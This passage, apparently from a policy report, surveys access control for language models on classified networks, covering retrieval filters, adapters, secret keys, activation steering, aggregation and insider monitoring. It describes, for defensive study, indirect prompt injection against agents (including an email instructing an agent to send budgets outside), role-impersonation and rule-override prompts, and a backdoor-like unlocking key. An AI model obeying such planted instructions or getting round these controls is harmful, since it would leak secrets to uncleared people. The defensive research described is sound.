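Most office software uses more flexible schemes. Role-based access control attaches permissions to jobs, so every logistics clerk can open the same folders. Attribute-based access control decides access using facts such as the user's project and nationality, the document's subject or the time of day. Metere objects that roles ignore how sensitive the data is, and that attribute rules are harder to verify and may drift from the intended policy. Metere's framework therefore uses Bell–LaPadula as the main rule and attributes for finer decisions within it. This division suits classified networks quite well, because clearances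 change slowly while need-to-know can change with every assignment.

### One answer from two compartments

Suppose that a model has read one Secret document in compartment A and another in compartment B. An answer based on both takes the higher of the two levels and all of the compartments:

Secret, {A} combined with Secret, {B} gives Secret, {A, B}

A user cleared for Secret and compartment A, but not compartment B, may not see an answer generated from documents in both compartments. This applies even if the answer seems to be entirely about A, because a model can draw on everything in its input and nobody can reliably tell from the wording which document influenced a sentence.

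Training a separate model for each set of permissions would avoid this problem, and would also keep dangerous abilities apart. *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes something similar for NATO's clearance levels. Each role would have five "experts" (smaller networks inside a larger system), one for each of four classification levels and one for unclassified material, so four roles would need 20. Compartments make the number grow much faster, since ten compartments allow 1,024 different combinations at each level. An agency would only need the combinations that its staff hold, but each one would add to the cost of training.

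A second option is to let one model read everything and restrict it to users who are cleared for everything. This keeps the secrets safe, but hardly anyone could use the model.

The third option is to filter documents before the model reads them. For each question, the system retrieves only documents that the user may read. If the user is cleared for Secret, {A}, the retrieved documents can't raise the answer's label above that, and one model can serve everybody. This is probably the best choice for most agencies, but it works only if every user has permission to see all the material used in training. Özgür and Uygun warn that someone with a Confidential clearance might otherwise get a model to reproduce a Secret NATO document. Ahmadi and colleagues describe removing a document from a trained model later as extremely difficult or impossible.

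*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes models that US Army researchers trained in a way that meets this condition. The researchers taught the models army terminology from more than 4,300 unclassified publications, and they consider it very unlikely that the models would produce classified material. An agency could give such a model secret documents with each question and remove them afterwards.

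### How permission-filtered retrieval works

Permission-filtered retrieval is retrieval-augmented generation with an access check before the search. A complete system would work roughly as follows:

1. When staff add a document, the software splits it into passages and gives each passage a label. Ahmadi and colleagues got the best results with passages of 300 to 1,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words.
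2. When a user signs in, the system looks up their clearance, compartments and roles in the agency's directory.
3. When the user asks a question, the system searches only the passages that the user may read.
4. The system adds the best matches to the question, and the model writes an answer.
5. The system gives the answer the combined label of those passages before storing it or sending it anywhere.

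Özgür and Uygun propose, without test results, that the system filter out text the user may not see before it searches. If it searched everything and then asked the model to leave out the secret text, that text would already be in the model's input.

The filter can still leak if a label is wrong. If somebody has marked a Secret paragraph as unclassified, the system will give it to any user whose question matches it. Splitting documents into passages can also introduce errors, because each paragraph in an American classified document usually has its own marking, and a careless split can separate the two. Giving every passage the highest label in the document would avoid this, but it would also hide many harmless paragraphs from people who need them.

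Records of who may see what can also be wrong. The DoW inspector general's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) examined Advana, a large store of military data with AI tools for analysing it. The department's AI office had granted special privileges to 26 of 29 users without accurate and complete request forms, and had no effective process for monitoring access. It had also connected 78 of 387 non-financial data systems without first signing agreements with their owners. Officials blamed staff shortages and turnover, and said they had not thought the requirements applied to every system.

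The audit was mainly about whether Advana's data was reliable, and an incomplete form doesn't prove that somebody should have been refused access. But a retrieval filter depends on records like these, and it will apply a permission even if it was granted by mistake. The department fully accepted only two of the inspector general's 12 recommendations.

Shared caches are another weak point. A cache stores recent work so the computer doesn't have to repeat it. Suppose an analyst cleared for A and B asks about a foreign submarine, and the system saves the answer. If someone cleared only for A asks the same question an hour later, a badly designed system might return the saved answer without searching again, so the filter would never run. The system should check the label on a saved answer before returning it, or keep a separate cache for each set of permissions.

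Ahmadi and colleagues propose a stricter separation. In their example, five operators each have permission to see data about one type of helicopter. Each would get a separate copy of the model in a container, an isolated software environment with its own memory, document index and output folder. The system would create the container when the operator signs in and destroy it when the session ends. This should prevent most accidental leaks between users, though it would use more computing power than a shared service.

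If the analyst saves a summary of A and B in a team folder, the system may treat it as a new file and give it the folder's label. Colleagues cleared only for A could then retrieve material from B even if no software malfunctions. To prevent this, the summary has to inherit the combined label of A and B, and so does any later summary based on it. Over time, more text ends up with high labels, so someone with the authority to lower them has to review the useful summaries occasionally.

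Conversation memory can also expose information a user is no longer cleared to see. If the analyst leaves the programme behind compartment B, the directory may remove her access that afternoon, but her old conversations still contain B's secrets, and the model could use them to answer a question the next day. A system that remembers conversations needs to check each stored message against the user's current permissions, because a check at sign-in covers only new searches.

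### Agents and information-flow control

An agent can also leak information by acting on it, for example by reading a secret file and then sending an email. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and tracks them through every step of a task, so the system can block a step that would send data to the wrong place.

Researchers have built such systems mainly to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or email and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An insider could use this method too. A clerk without access to compartment B might plant instructions in a shared file and wait for a better-cleared colleague's agent to read it.

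*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao, 2024) presents f-secure, a system that separates planning from execution. A language model plans each step using only trusted information. A separate executor follows the plan and may handle untrusted data. A security monitor checks labels and keeps untrusted text away from the planner. When the system combines a trusted file with an untrusted one, it labels the result untrusted.

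In one case study, a user asked an agent to read emails about budgets and notify a manager if any budget exceeded $1,000. One email, sent by an attacker, contained an instruction to send all the budgets to an outside address. SecGPT, a comparison system, followed the instruction. The f-secure monitor let the planner read the two genuine emails but withheld the attacker's.

Wu and colleagues also proved a general guarantee. Let *Q₁* and *Q₂* be two collections of information that contain the same trusted items but may differ in their untrusted ones. For any query *q* and any sequence of steps *π*,

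Pr(*π* | *q*, *Q₁*) = Pr(*π* | *q*, *Q₂*)

Changing the untrusted information can't affect how likely the agent is to take any particular sequence of steps. It can still change the data those steps process, so an attacker might put a false figure into a summary. The system stopped every attack the researchers tested.

*ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness in f-secure, which trusts the descriptions of the apps that an agent uses, so a malicious app could put instructions there. The ACE system first writes an abstract plan using only the user's request and no information about which apps are installed. It then matches each step to a real app and checks whether the plan would send data anywhere it shouldn't go. Finally, it runs each app in its own container with only the data and privileges that the app needs. In one example, ACE rejects a plan before running any of it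 because the plan would pass bank details labelled "financial" to an email app cleared only for "personal" data.

Li and colleagues tested ACE on 1,054 attempted prompt injections, about half of which tried to steal data. None succeeded, because ACE never lets a language model read an app's output. With the best combination of models, ACE completed 75.2 per cent of the users' tasks, so the protection may make it considerably less useful. The design also suits some office work badly, because an agent can't plan in advance how to deal with a morning's emails if the right response depends on what they say.

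Both systems are good evidence that controls outside a model can stop attacks that would succeed against the model alone. They are weaker evidence about insiders, because both are designed on the assumption that the user is trustworthy. ACE relies on users to label their requests and data sources, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it won't detect a leak if a user mislabels something. A spy could do this on purpose. A government system would need to take the labels from its documents and directory, and prevent ordinary users from changing them.

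The f-secure labels indicate whether information is trustworthy, not whether it is secret. The paper's configuration also lets users treat messages from colleagues as trusted. That is reasonable for a company worried about outsiders, but it would not block the clerk's planted instructions.

### Aggregation

A combination of documents can be more sensitive than any one of them. A fuel order, a leave calendar and a request for interpreters may each be harmless, but together they could reveal where and when a unit will deploy. This is called aggregation, and American officials also call it classification by compilation. The controls described so far do not account for it, because they treat a combination as only as sensitive as its most sensitive part. Under Bell–LaPadula, for example, an answer drawn from two unclassified documents is unclassified.

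Document permissions fail to prevent aggregation because they apply to one document at a time. The fuel order, the calendar and the request are all labeled correctly, and the user is allowed to read each one, so the filter is right to allow all three. The system then labels the answer unclassified, although it contains a fact that the government would classify as Secret.

This problem is much older than language models. A patient analyst with the same three documents could reach the same conclusion, but a model can search thousands of documents in seconds for someone who would never have thought to compare them. A post on a Canisius University blog contrasts language models with older inference software. People wrote the rules for that software, and there were few enough to check what it might reveal, whereas nobody can list every conclusion a language model might draw.

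The post gives a deliberately simple example in which ChatGPT received two articles about invented animals, Omigars and Drevils. It concluded that Omigars might not like the way Drevils bark. Neither article stated this conclusion, so there was no existing label to copy.

The author considers having human experts or a second model check answers before users see them. There aren't enough experts to review every answer. A Top Secret model could review a Secret model's answers, but any verdict that an answer was Top Secret would send information down to the lower network. The author thinks the agency would then have to take the Secret model offline immediately and clean the machine. Silently blocking the answer might be less disruptive, but an attentive user could still learn that their question had touched on something important.

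Ahmadi and colleagues are particularly concerned about controlled unclassified information. Nobody needs a clearance to see it, so a model on an unclassified network may give very many people access to it. If the model combines this material into something classified, the result will be on a network not approved to hold it. The user might become an insider threat by accident, just by asking a question. Someone who means harm can also supply the missing information in the prompt and let the model combine it with the rest.

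The study's experiment doesn't show how likely this is. The researchers took 15 internal design documents for a piece of software, nine of which mentioned Unreal Engine, the tool used to build it. They removed about 70 per cent of all the references by deleting those in four of the nine, then trained a small model on the result. The model still named Unreal Engine when asked what the developers had used, but it may have learned the answer directly from the references that remained. A better test would remove every direct reference and leave only clues.

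Their proposals are more useful than the experiment. Before training or deployment, an agency should work out which combinations of its information would be too sensitive and who will use the model. It should then teach users about those limits, give each project its own document index and access list, and start with small systems that have few users. Separate indexes help because the model can't combine documents it can't reach together, but this protection fails if the fuel order, the calendar and the request all belong in the same index, as they might for a logistics team.

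Agencies can't review every combination of documents in advance. A collection of one million documents contains about 500 billion pairs, and a dangerous combination may involve three or more documents. Rules about categories are more practical. A rule could raise the label of any answer that uses both fuel orders and leave calendars. A system could also check what the user has already seen. Metere discusses a scheme called Brewer–Nash, devised for conflicts of interest in finance, in which users who read one set of files lose access to another. An agency could adapt this so that someone who had read the fuel orders could no longer open the calendars. But a logistics planner may need both, and two colleagues could each read one set and share what they learned.

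Ruiz and Sell, the army researchers, describe classification by compilation as a risk with all language models and ask others to help measure it. Until someone does, it's hard to know how often it causes problems. The case for small, separate document collections is still fairly strong, because they also limit the damage from wrong labels.

### The army's NGC2 memo

In a prototype of its Next Generation Command and Control system (NGC2), the US Army found a much more basic problem than aggregation. NGC2 connects soldiers, vehicles, sensors and commanders. The defence technology company Anduril was developing it with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract.

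Gabriele Chiulli, the army official responsible for authorising Anduril and Palantir's prototype battlefield communication system, assessed its security in an internal memo on 5 September 2025. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," he wrote. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, reported for Reuters that any authorised user could reach all of the system's applications and data, whatever their clearance or need-to-know. The system also kept no log of what users did.

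According to the memo, NGC2 also hosted other companies' applications that the army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli warned that the combined failings left the system vulnerable to insider threats and outside attacks (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

Anduril told Reuters that it had already dealt with the concerns in the memo as part of normal development. Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leonel Garciga, the army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities.

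Prototypes normally have security flaws, and the memo is evidence that the army's review process found them. But Garciga's reply was mainly about flaws in code, which developers can often repair quickly. Letting everyone see everything is a design problem, and to fix it the army has to label its data, keep accurate records of what each person may see, and check every request against both. Neither Garciga nor Anduril described how NGC2 now does this.

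Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that the army scanned the code of each of NGC2's more than 40 applications before use. During a test, monitoring software detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. These measures help against bad software, but they wouldn't stop a soldier with a valid login from reading files he has no reason to see. Soldiers had complained about typing long passwords in combat gloves, so developers let them log in just once. This is sensible in a moving vehicle, but it makes the later checks on each request more important.

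Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division was testing NGC2, called it "ready but not done". In October 2026 Anduril won a five-year army contract worth up to $1.8 billion to supply the system to more units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (2026).

The wider department wants to move towards data-centric security, which protects the data itself as well as the networks that carry it. DoD OIG (2025), the same inspector general's office under its legal name, found some progress in using this approach to share information with allies. However, the Air Force had not clearly defined what its system for connecting American and partner networks had to do to count as fully working.

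### The Pentagon's classification pilot

All of these designs need correct labels, and the department admits it often gets them wrong. A public notice in August 2026 described hundreds of officials using outdated tools to classify information, with high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also has a backlog of about 140 million printed pages.

On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot of AI for this work. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the department will begin a small deployment within six months, using a set of Air Force tools called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions, the first decisions that information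 needs protection. Until now, specially designated officials have been responsible for these decisions. The department did not immediately say which AI models the pilot would use.

Better labels would improve almost every other access control. A retrieval filter, for example, would hide fewer harmless documents and release fewer sensitive ones. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce both kinds of mistake. He thinks most of the information is probably not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much.

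Wallin also warned that AI could make mistakes faster, and that releasing many documents quickly could help an adversary piece together a secret. Unlike an official's misjudgment of a single report, a mistaken rule in an automated system could give thousands of reports too low a label, and a language model could then retrieve any of them for users with a low clearance. The department could limit this danger by letting the system raise labels by itself but requiring a person to approve any reduction.

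ACME would also be an attractive target for an insider. Someone who could alter its rules could lower the label on the documents they wanted, and the retrieval system would deliver those documents like any other permitted file. The insider would not need to break into a compartment or deceive a model.

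## Can access rules be built into the model itself?

A filter that hides documents from a model protects only the documents the model looks up when somebody asks a question. If an agency trains a model on restricted documents, their contents alter the model's weights, and the model uses the same weights to answer everyone. The agency can still lock the original files, but what the model learned from them is spread across billions of weights, and file permissions can't cover some weights and not others.

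An agency might still want to train a model on its documents, because retrieving them when needed has limits. Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) point out in *AdapterSwap* that a model can read only so much retrieved text at once, that long inputs slow it down, and that the search may miss the right passage. A separate model for each access level would keep the secrets apart, but *DOMBA* (2025), another proposal for access-controlled models, warns that each model might be of little use because it would learn from so little data.

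Researchers have tried to build several sets of permissions into one model by storing restricted knowledge in detachable parts, requiring a secret key to unlock it, adjusting the model's internal calculations for each user, and training the model to refuse requests based on the user's role. Only the first method removes the restricted knowledge from the model when an unauthorized user is asking.

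### Separate adapters for separate data

Training an existing model further on new data is called fine-tuning. Normally it changes the model's own weights. A cheaper method leaves those weights alone and trains a small add-on called an adapter. In the most common kind, known as LoRA, the model calculates with

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

where *W* is a large table of numbers in the original model, and *A* and *B* are much smaller tables that hold what the model learned from the new documents. If the software leaves out *BA*, the model is exactly what it was before the fine-tuning.

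An adapter is a file, so file permissions become useful again. An adapter trained on Secret documents from compartment A can carry the label Secret, {A}, and the system can refuse to load it for anyone without that access. Adapters resemble the removable modules that Roland and colleagues built for dangerous subjects, except that an agency can add adapters to a finished model.

AdapterSwap works like this:

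1. The agency sorts its documents into groups with the same access rules, and splits large groups further if that makes training easier.
2. It trains one adapter on each group.
3. It trains a small search model to recognise which group a question is about.
4. When a user asks something, the system rules out the adapters that the user may not use, then loads the most relevant of the rest.

Fleshman and colleagues tested this on about a million public web pages from 21 sites, including a news broadcaster and a travel guide, and treated each site as a separate access group. They gave four models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the first half of a page and had them predict the second half. They scored the predictions by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model is roughly as uncertain about each next word, or part of a word, as if it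 were choosing among four equally likely options.

With every adapter available, perplexity ranged from 1.9 for Mistral to 4.2 for Falcon. When the researchers withheld the adapter for the relevant site, perplexity rose to 28.2 for Mistral and 16.1 for Falcon, and the other two models also did much worse. Whenever the right adapter was off limits, the system loaded one for a different website, which may account for some of the rise. The experiment therefore shows how much performance an unauthorised user loses, but the assurance that they cannot reach restricted pages comes from the system's design.

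Adapters also make it easier to correct mistakes. If an agency trains a model on a mislabelled document, it only has to delete and retrain the adapter that used that document. Fleshman and colleagues estimate that this is up to 80 times more efficient than fine-tuning on the whole collection again.

### Users with access to several compartments

Adapters work best when each user needs only one. Many cleared users have access to several compartments and would need several adapters, but combining adapters can badly damage a model. When AdapterSwap averaged the three most relevant adapters instead of loading the best one, the Gemma model's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 1,456.

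*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of serving users with several permissions. Activate switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their effects. Merge combines the adapters into a new one in advance. Union trains a new adapter on all the data that a particular combination of permissions allows.

They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on five public datasets, including questions about general knowledge and biological, chemical and cyber weapons, Reuters news articles, and medical papers. Union worked best. On general knowledge questions, for a user with access to two subjects, the gap in the Llama model's accuracy between the right adapter and the wrong one was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1 with Union, compared with 0.20 with Activate and 0.18 with Merge. Activate became nearly useless with more than two subjects.

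Union needs a separate adapter for every combination of permissions, so an agency would have to train on the same documents many times. Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't scale beyond a handful of data groups or support deep hierarchies of overlapping groups. This is a serious problem for classified information, which has both levels and overlapping compartments.

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) keeps the adapters separate and merges their responses according to how relevant each adapter is to the question. This avoids training for every combination, and its reported results match or exceed those of the leading methods for mixing adapters.

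### Access advantage

An agency that uses adapters needs to check that the system loads the right one. Jayaraman and colleagues propose a measure called access advantage. They define a security domain as a set of records that all require the same credentials. A model has an access advantage of at least *α* for a user if

E[ relv(*f*(*q*), *Sᵤ*) ⊖ relv(*f*(*q*), *Sᵥ*) ] ≥ *α*

Here *q* is a question about data the user is allowed to see, and *f*(*q*) is the model's response. *Sᵤ* is the set of domains the user can access, and *Sᵥ* is a set of domains that doesn't overlap with *Sᵤ*. The function relv gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well a response reflects the data in a set of domains. The symbol ⊖ stands for some way of comparing two scores, such as subtraction, and E is the average over many questions and sets.

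Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about compartment A. The model answers 80 correctly with A's adapter loaded and 30 with B's, a difference of 0.50. On 100 questions about B, it answers 70 correctly with B's adapter and 40 with A's, a difference of 0.30. The average access advantage is 0.40. For exact answers like these, Jayaraman and colleagues consider anything above 0.2 enough to conclude that the controls work.

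Access advantage is better at catching software mistakes, such as an adapter assigned to the wrong group, than at measuring how many secrets have leaked. With a score of 0.40, the model may have answered those 30 questions about A from general knowledge or by guessing, so the other 60 per cent didn't necessarily leak. A high score shows only that the two adapters behave differently, and some information may still have leaked.

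The gap in answer quality can also be misleadingly small. It was close to zero on the medical papers because the researchers had divided one collection into ten similar groups. They therefore tested whether an auditor could tell from the model's output which group's adapter was active. With one active domain and the best available test, the auditor scored at least 0.99 on all five datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

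They also prove that every response uses only the original model and adapters trained on domains the user may access. The proof assumes that the surrounding system has an accurate, tamper-proof record of each user's permissions.

### A secret key that unlocks knowledge

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) leaves restricted knowledge in the model and trains the model to respond to a key, a string of ten random tokens. The key works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that attackers sometimes train into a model, but here the model's owner installs it.

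The owner sorts questions into public and privileged ones and writes a detailed answer and a refusal for each privileged question. Training teaches the model to prefer the detailed answer if the key is present and the refusal if it isn't. The model answers public questions normally either way. Once the model is in use, the key goes into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede a user's question.

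Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on two kinds of privileged knowledge: medical advice, based on about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors, and facts about 20 of 200 invented authors. The key did little harm to the models' general ability. With the key, the Llama 3 model scored 92.5 out of 100 on medical questions, slightly higher than the 91.8 scored by a model fine-tuned without a lock.

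SudoLM's access control worked very well on medical questions and less well on questions about the authors. Its headline scores for the authors are between 97 and 99 out of 100, but a model that ignored the key and answered every question would have scored 95, because the test contained ten times as many questions to answer as to refuse. The reported precision and recall imply that without the key, the three models answered about 69, 5 and 43 of the 400 protected questions. The highest of these is 17 per cent, while the equivalent figure for medicine was below 1 per cent.

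Liu and colleagues also tried 30 random keys of different lengths, and report that the models refused every privileged question. This is hard to reconcile with the models answering some privileged questions when given no key at all, unless the two tests counted refusals differently. Guessing a key is not a realistic threat, because Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of ten tokens. An insider would more likely copy the key from a colleague, or keep rephrasing a question until the model answered without it.

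SudoLM has a single fixed key, which is a particular problem for a government. If someone leaks the key, the agency has to retrain the model with a new one, and it can't tell from the log which authorised person leaked it. The agency could reduce the danger by having its software add the key after a user signs in, so that users never see it, but the key would then do little that an ordinary login doesn't already do.

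Later designs are more flexible. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, by Khan, gives each role its own key and scrambles the model's internal calculations if the key is wrong. *sudoLLM*, by Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, adds subtle signals about the user to each question and trains the model to release sensitive information only when those signals indicate permission.

### Steering the model's calculations

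As a model processes a question, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can change a model's behaviour without retraining it by adding to these numbers while it runs. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes AAAC, a method that uses this technique to enforce permissions.

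They found that the same question produces noticeably different activations when the model handles it under different permissions, especially in the middle layers. AAAC runs sample questions for each department of a company and averages the activations to get an "anchor", a typical point for that department. When an employee asks a question, the system measures how far the activations are from the anchor for that employee's department. It lets the model answer if the distance is small and refuses if it is very large. In between, it changes the activations *h* to

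*h* + *α*(*c* − *h*) − *β* Σ(*cⱼ* − *h*)

where *c* is the employee's own anchor and each *cⱼ* is the anchor of a department the employee may not access. The term with *α* pulls the activations towards the permitted anchor, and the term with *β* pushes them away from the others.

The researchers tested AAAC on Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 7B, using 11,000 synthetic questions for five departments, such as Finance and Legal. They compared it with a model given no permission rules and one given the rules in its prompt. Their main measure was the permission violation rate, defined as the normalised occurrence in the model's output of terms restricted to another department.

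Suppose a salesperson gets a 200-word answer that contains two terms reserved for Finance. Dividing the number of restricted terms by the number of words gives a rate of 0.01, though other ways of normalising would give other figures. This kind of measure misses secrets expressed in ordinary words. A sentence revealing that a takeover will close in March might contain no restricted terms and so score zero. The measure also gives trivial and damaging terms the same weight.

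On ordinary questions, AAAC had violation rates of 0.005 to 0.009, compared with 0.018 to 0.033 for rules in the prompt. Even the models with no rules scored below 0.05, so this was not a very hard test. The difference was clearest with prompts written as if they came from someone in another role. About 90 per cent of these succeeded against a model with no rules, compared with 28 to 31 per cent against rules in the prompt and 8 to 10 per cent against AAAC.

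This improvement makes sense because the system chooses the anchor from the user's login and ignores who the user claims to be. Still, a 9 per cent success rate isn't reassuring if an insider can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 9 per cent chance, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 61 per cent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, but Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can ask unlimited questions. Their threat model excludes stolen logins. They also test only single questions, so someone who collected a secret in pieces over a long conversation might do better.

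*PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method, but in its tests the restricted text is in the model's input, not its weights. For instance, a hospital accountant might ask about a medical record that the model can read in full but the accountant may see only in part. PERMIT learns which directions in the activations change with permissions and adjusts only those. On Qwen2.5 7B, 13 of 3,584 dimensions accounted for 80 per cent of the change.

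With no rules, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B disclosed restricted information in about 97 per cent of test cases. Rules in the prompt cut this to 9.0 per cent for Llama but only to 42.2 per cent for Qwen. The better of Permit's two versions cut it to zero for Llama and 2.5 per cent for Qwen. When prompts told Llama to ignore its rules or claimed administrator rights, it leaked 14.0 per cent of the time with rules in the prompt and 1.0 per cent with Permit. An earlier steering method, ControlNet, leaked 7.8 per cent of the time and withheld more of the information that users were allowed to see.

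Sun and colleagues don't offer a formal guarantee, and they recommend using Permit in addition to ordinary access controls. If a user isn't allowed to see any part of a document, filtering it out beforehand is safer. Permit seems more useful for records that mix permitted and forbidden details and are hard to split.

### Teaching a model to refuse by role

The simplest approach is to tell the model who is asking and what that person may see, then rely on it to refuse requests for anything else. Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but here the model also has to check each request against an access policy.

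Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested this with questions about databases. The model had to either translate each question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, or deny access. They added four roles to each of 233 databases, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. Because the rules named exact tables and columns, a simple program could check whether each refusal was right.

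The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single model read the policy and made the access decision. In the second, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the policy. For the third, they fine-tuned a model on correct answers and refusals. They scored the designs using F1, which combines the share of refusals that were correct with the share of forbidden requests that the model refused. A perfect score is 1.

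| Design | Spider databases | BIRD databases |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no examples in the prompt | 0.60–0.83 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Separate checker, no examples in the prompt | 0.87–0.88 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Fine-tuned on Spider | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65–0.66 |

Fine-tuning gave the best result on databases like those the model had trained on, but a much worse one on others. Even in the best case, a fine-tuned Mistral model let through about 7 per cent of forbidden requests. On BIRD, where the databases were larger and had longer policies, it let through 19 per cent, and 44 per cent of its refusals were mistakes. Long policies also made every design less reliable, which matters for government use because government access rules are rarely short. The score for two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one writing and one checking, fell from 0.90 with short policies to 0.69 with long ones.

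Checking with a second model is therefore better than trusting the first, but neither is necessary in this case, because the program that determined the correct answers could also have enforced the policy, as ordinary databases already do. A model's judgement is more useful for rules that software can't check exactly, such as whether a summary reveals too much. Klisura and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to open-ended writing like this.

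### Comparing the results

| Study | Method | Test data | Restricted information | Role impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleshman and colleagues | Adapters | Public web pages | Perplexity of 15.2–68.0 without the right adapter, 1.9–4.2 with it | No figure |
| Jayaraman and colleagues | Adapters | Public questions, news and medical papers | Auditor identifies the active domain with a score of at least 0.99 | No figure |
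| Liu and colleagues | Secret key | Medical chats and invented authors | Without the key, answers under 1% of medical questions and 1–17% of those on authors | No figure |
| Zhang and colleagues | Steering | Synthetic company questions | Violation rate of 0.005–0.009 | 8–10% of attempts succeed |
| Sun and colleagues | Steering | Hospital records | 0–2.5% of answers leak | 1.0% of answers leak |
| Klisura and colleagues | Refusal by role | Database questions | F1 of 0.82–0.88 with a separate checker | No figure |

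These figures don't show which method is safest, because perplexity, restricted terms and correct refusals measure different things, and no two studies used the same data. Even Permit's lower impersonation figure of 1 per cent can't be compared with AAAC's 8 to 10 per cent, because the researchers used different attacks and counted failures differently. Permit's task was also slightly easier in one respect, because the secret was in a passage given to the model and not spread through its weights.

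Comparisons within a study are more informative. In both steering studies, rules in the prompt worked less well than steering, and Jayaraman and colleagues also found prompt-based control ineffective. Most of the models tested had between 7 and 14 billion parameters and are far less capable than those the Department of War now uses. A stronger model might follow a written policy more faithfully, but it might also be better at working out a secret from hints.

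### Guarantees and tendencies

If the system never loads compartment B's adapter, no prompt can extract what only that adapter learned. This guarantee depends on the labels, the login and the software that chooses adapters all being correct. Refusals based on a user's role don't provide such a guarantee, because the model has been given or has learned the information and only usually withholds it. SudoLM and steering mostly have the same weakness, even though SudoLM uses something that looks like a password.

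An insider without access to B who wanted its contents from a model with adapters would have to use a colleague's card, persuade an administrator to change a permission, or hope that somebody had trained another adapter on a mislabelled document. With the other methods, the insider could keep asking the model from their own desk. Impersonating a colleague in a prompt doesn't work on an adapter system, because the system doesn't use the prompt to identify the user.

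The guarantee doesn't stop an authorised user from misusing what B's adapter provides. It also doesn't stop a capable model from inferring one of B's secrets from documents in A, because the inference doesn't need B's adapter. The proof in *Permissioned LLMs* covers only which adapters produce an answer, so it doesn't rule out that somebody trained one of them on the wrong files.

A model's tendency to withhold sensitive information is still useful as a second layer of protection. A model that withholds a patient's phone number 99 per cent of the time prevents a lot of careless disclosure. Relying on that model to protect a spy's name would be a mistake, because a single failure could be fatal and a determined user can try many times.

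### Plans to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure facilities in which AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The Pentagon planned to first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. Aalok Mehta, who studies AI policy at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the magazine that a model trained on classified data could repeat it to users who weren't cleared to see it, particularly if several military departments shared the model.

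The report described plans and did not establish that any training had begun. The army models discussed earlier were trained only on unclassified publications. The May 2026 agreements with eight companies covered putting AI on classified networks, which doesn't necessarily involve training it there.

None of the six studies used classified documents or real security markings, so they are weak evidence of how well these methods would work in a classified facility. Corporate departments are also a poor substitute for compartments. A company may have five departments that seldom overlap, whereas an intelligence analyst may hold an unusual combination of accesses that changes several times a year. With Union, each new combination could require more training.

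Adapters would probably suit a large, stable group that shares one set of permissions, such as the staff of a single long-running programme. For everyone else, permission-filtered retrieval would usually be safer. The agency has to choose before training starts, because it can merge separate adapters later but has no reliable way to separate compartments after training one set of weights on them together.

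## How well can monitoring catch an insider?

Access rules can't stop people from misusing answers they are entitled to. To find people who do this, US agencies rely partly on user activity monitoring, which records and analyses what staff do on government networks. Monitoring is good at reconstructing what a known suspect did, but much worse at picking out one dangerous person among a million harmless ones.

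### What agencies must record

*Executive Order 13587* (2011), which President Obama signed after Chelsea Manning's leaks, requires every agency that operates or uses classified networks to run an insider threat programme. The order doesn't list what to record. The national policy that followed it, reprinted in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* (2011), added a duty to monitor what users do on classified networks. The Committee on National Security Systems supplied the technical details in its directive CNSSD 504 in February 2014.

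According to the National Insider Threat Task Force's *How CNSSD 504 Defines UAM*, the directive expects every agency to be able to:

- record keystrokes
- capture the full content of applications such as email and chat
- capture what is on the screen
- follow a document after somebody renames or moves it, which the directive calls file shadowing
- link all of this to a specific user

The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) has the same first four items, but its fifth is the ability to set alerts based on what users do. An agency needs both, since an alert that doesn't identify the user is little use and nobody can read everything.

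The guide applies these requirements to every device that holds or accesses national security information, including stand-alone computers, so agencies must monitor air-gapped terminals too. It also warns agencies not to confuse this monitoring with ordinary audit logs, which record events such as logins, file openings and printing but not keystrokes or screens.

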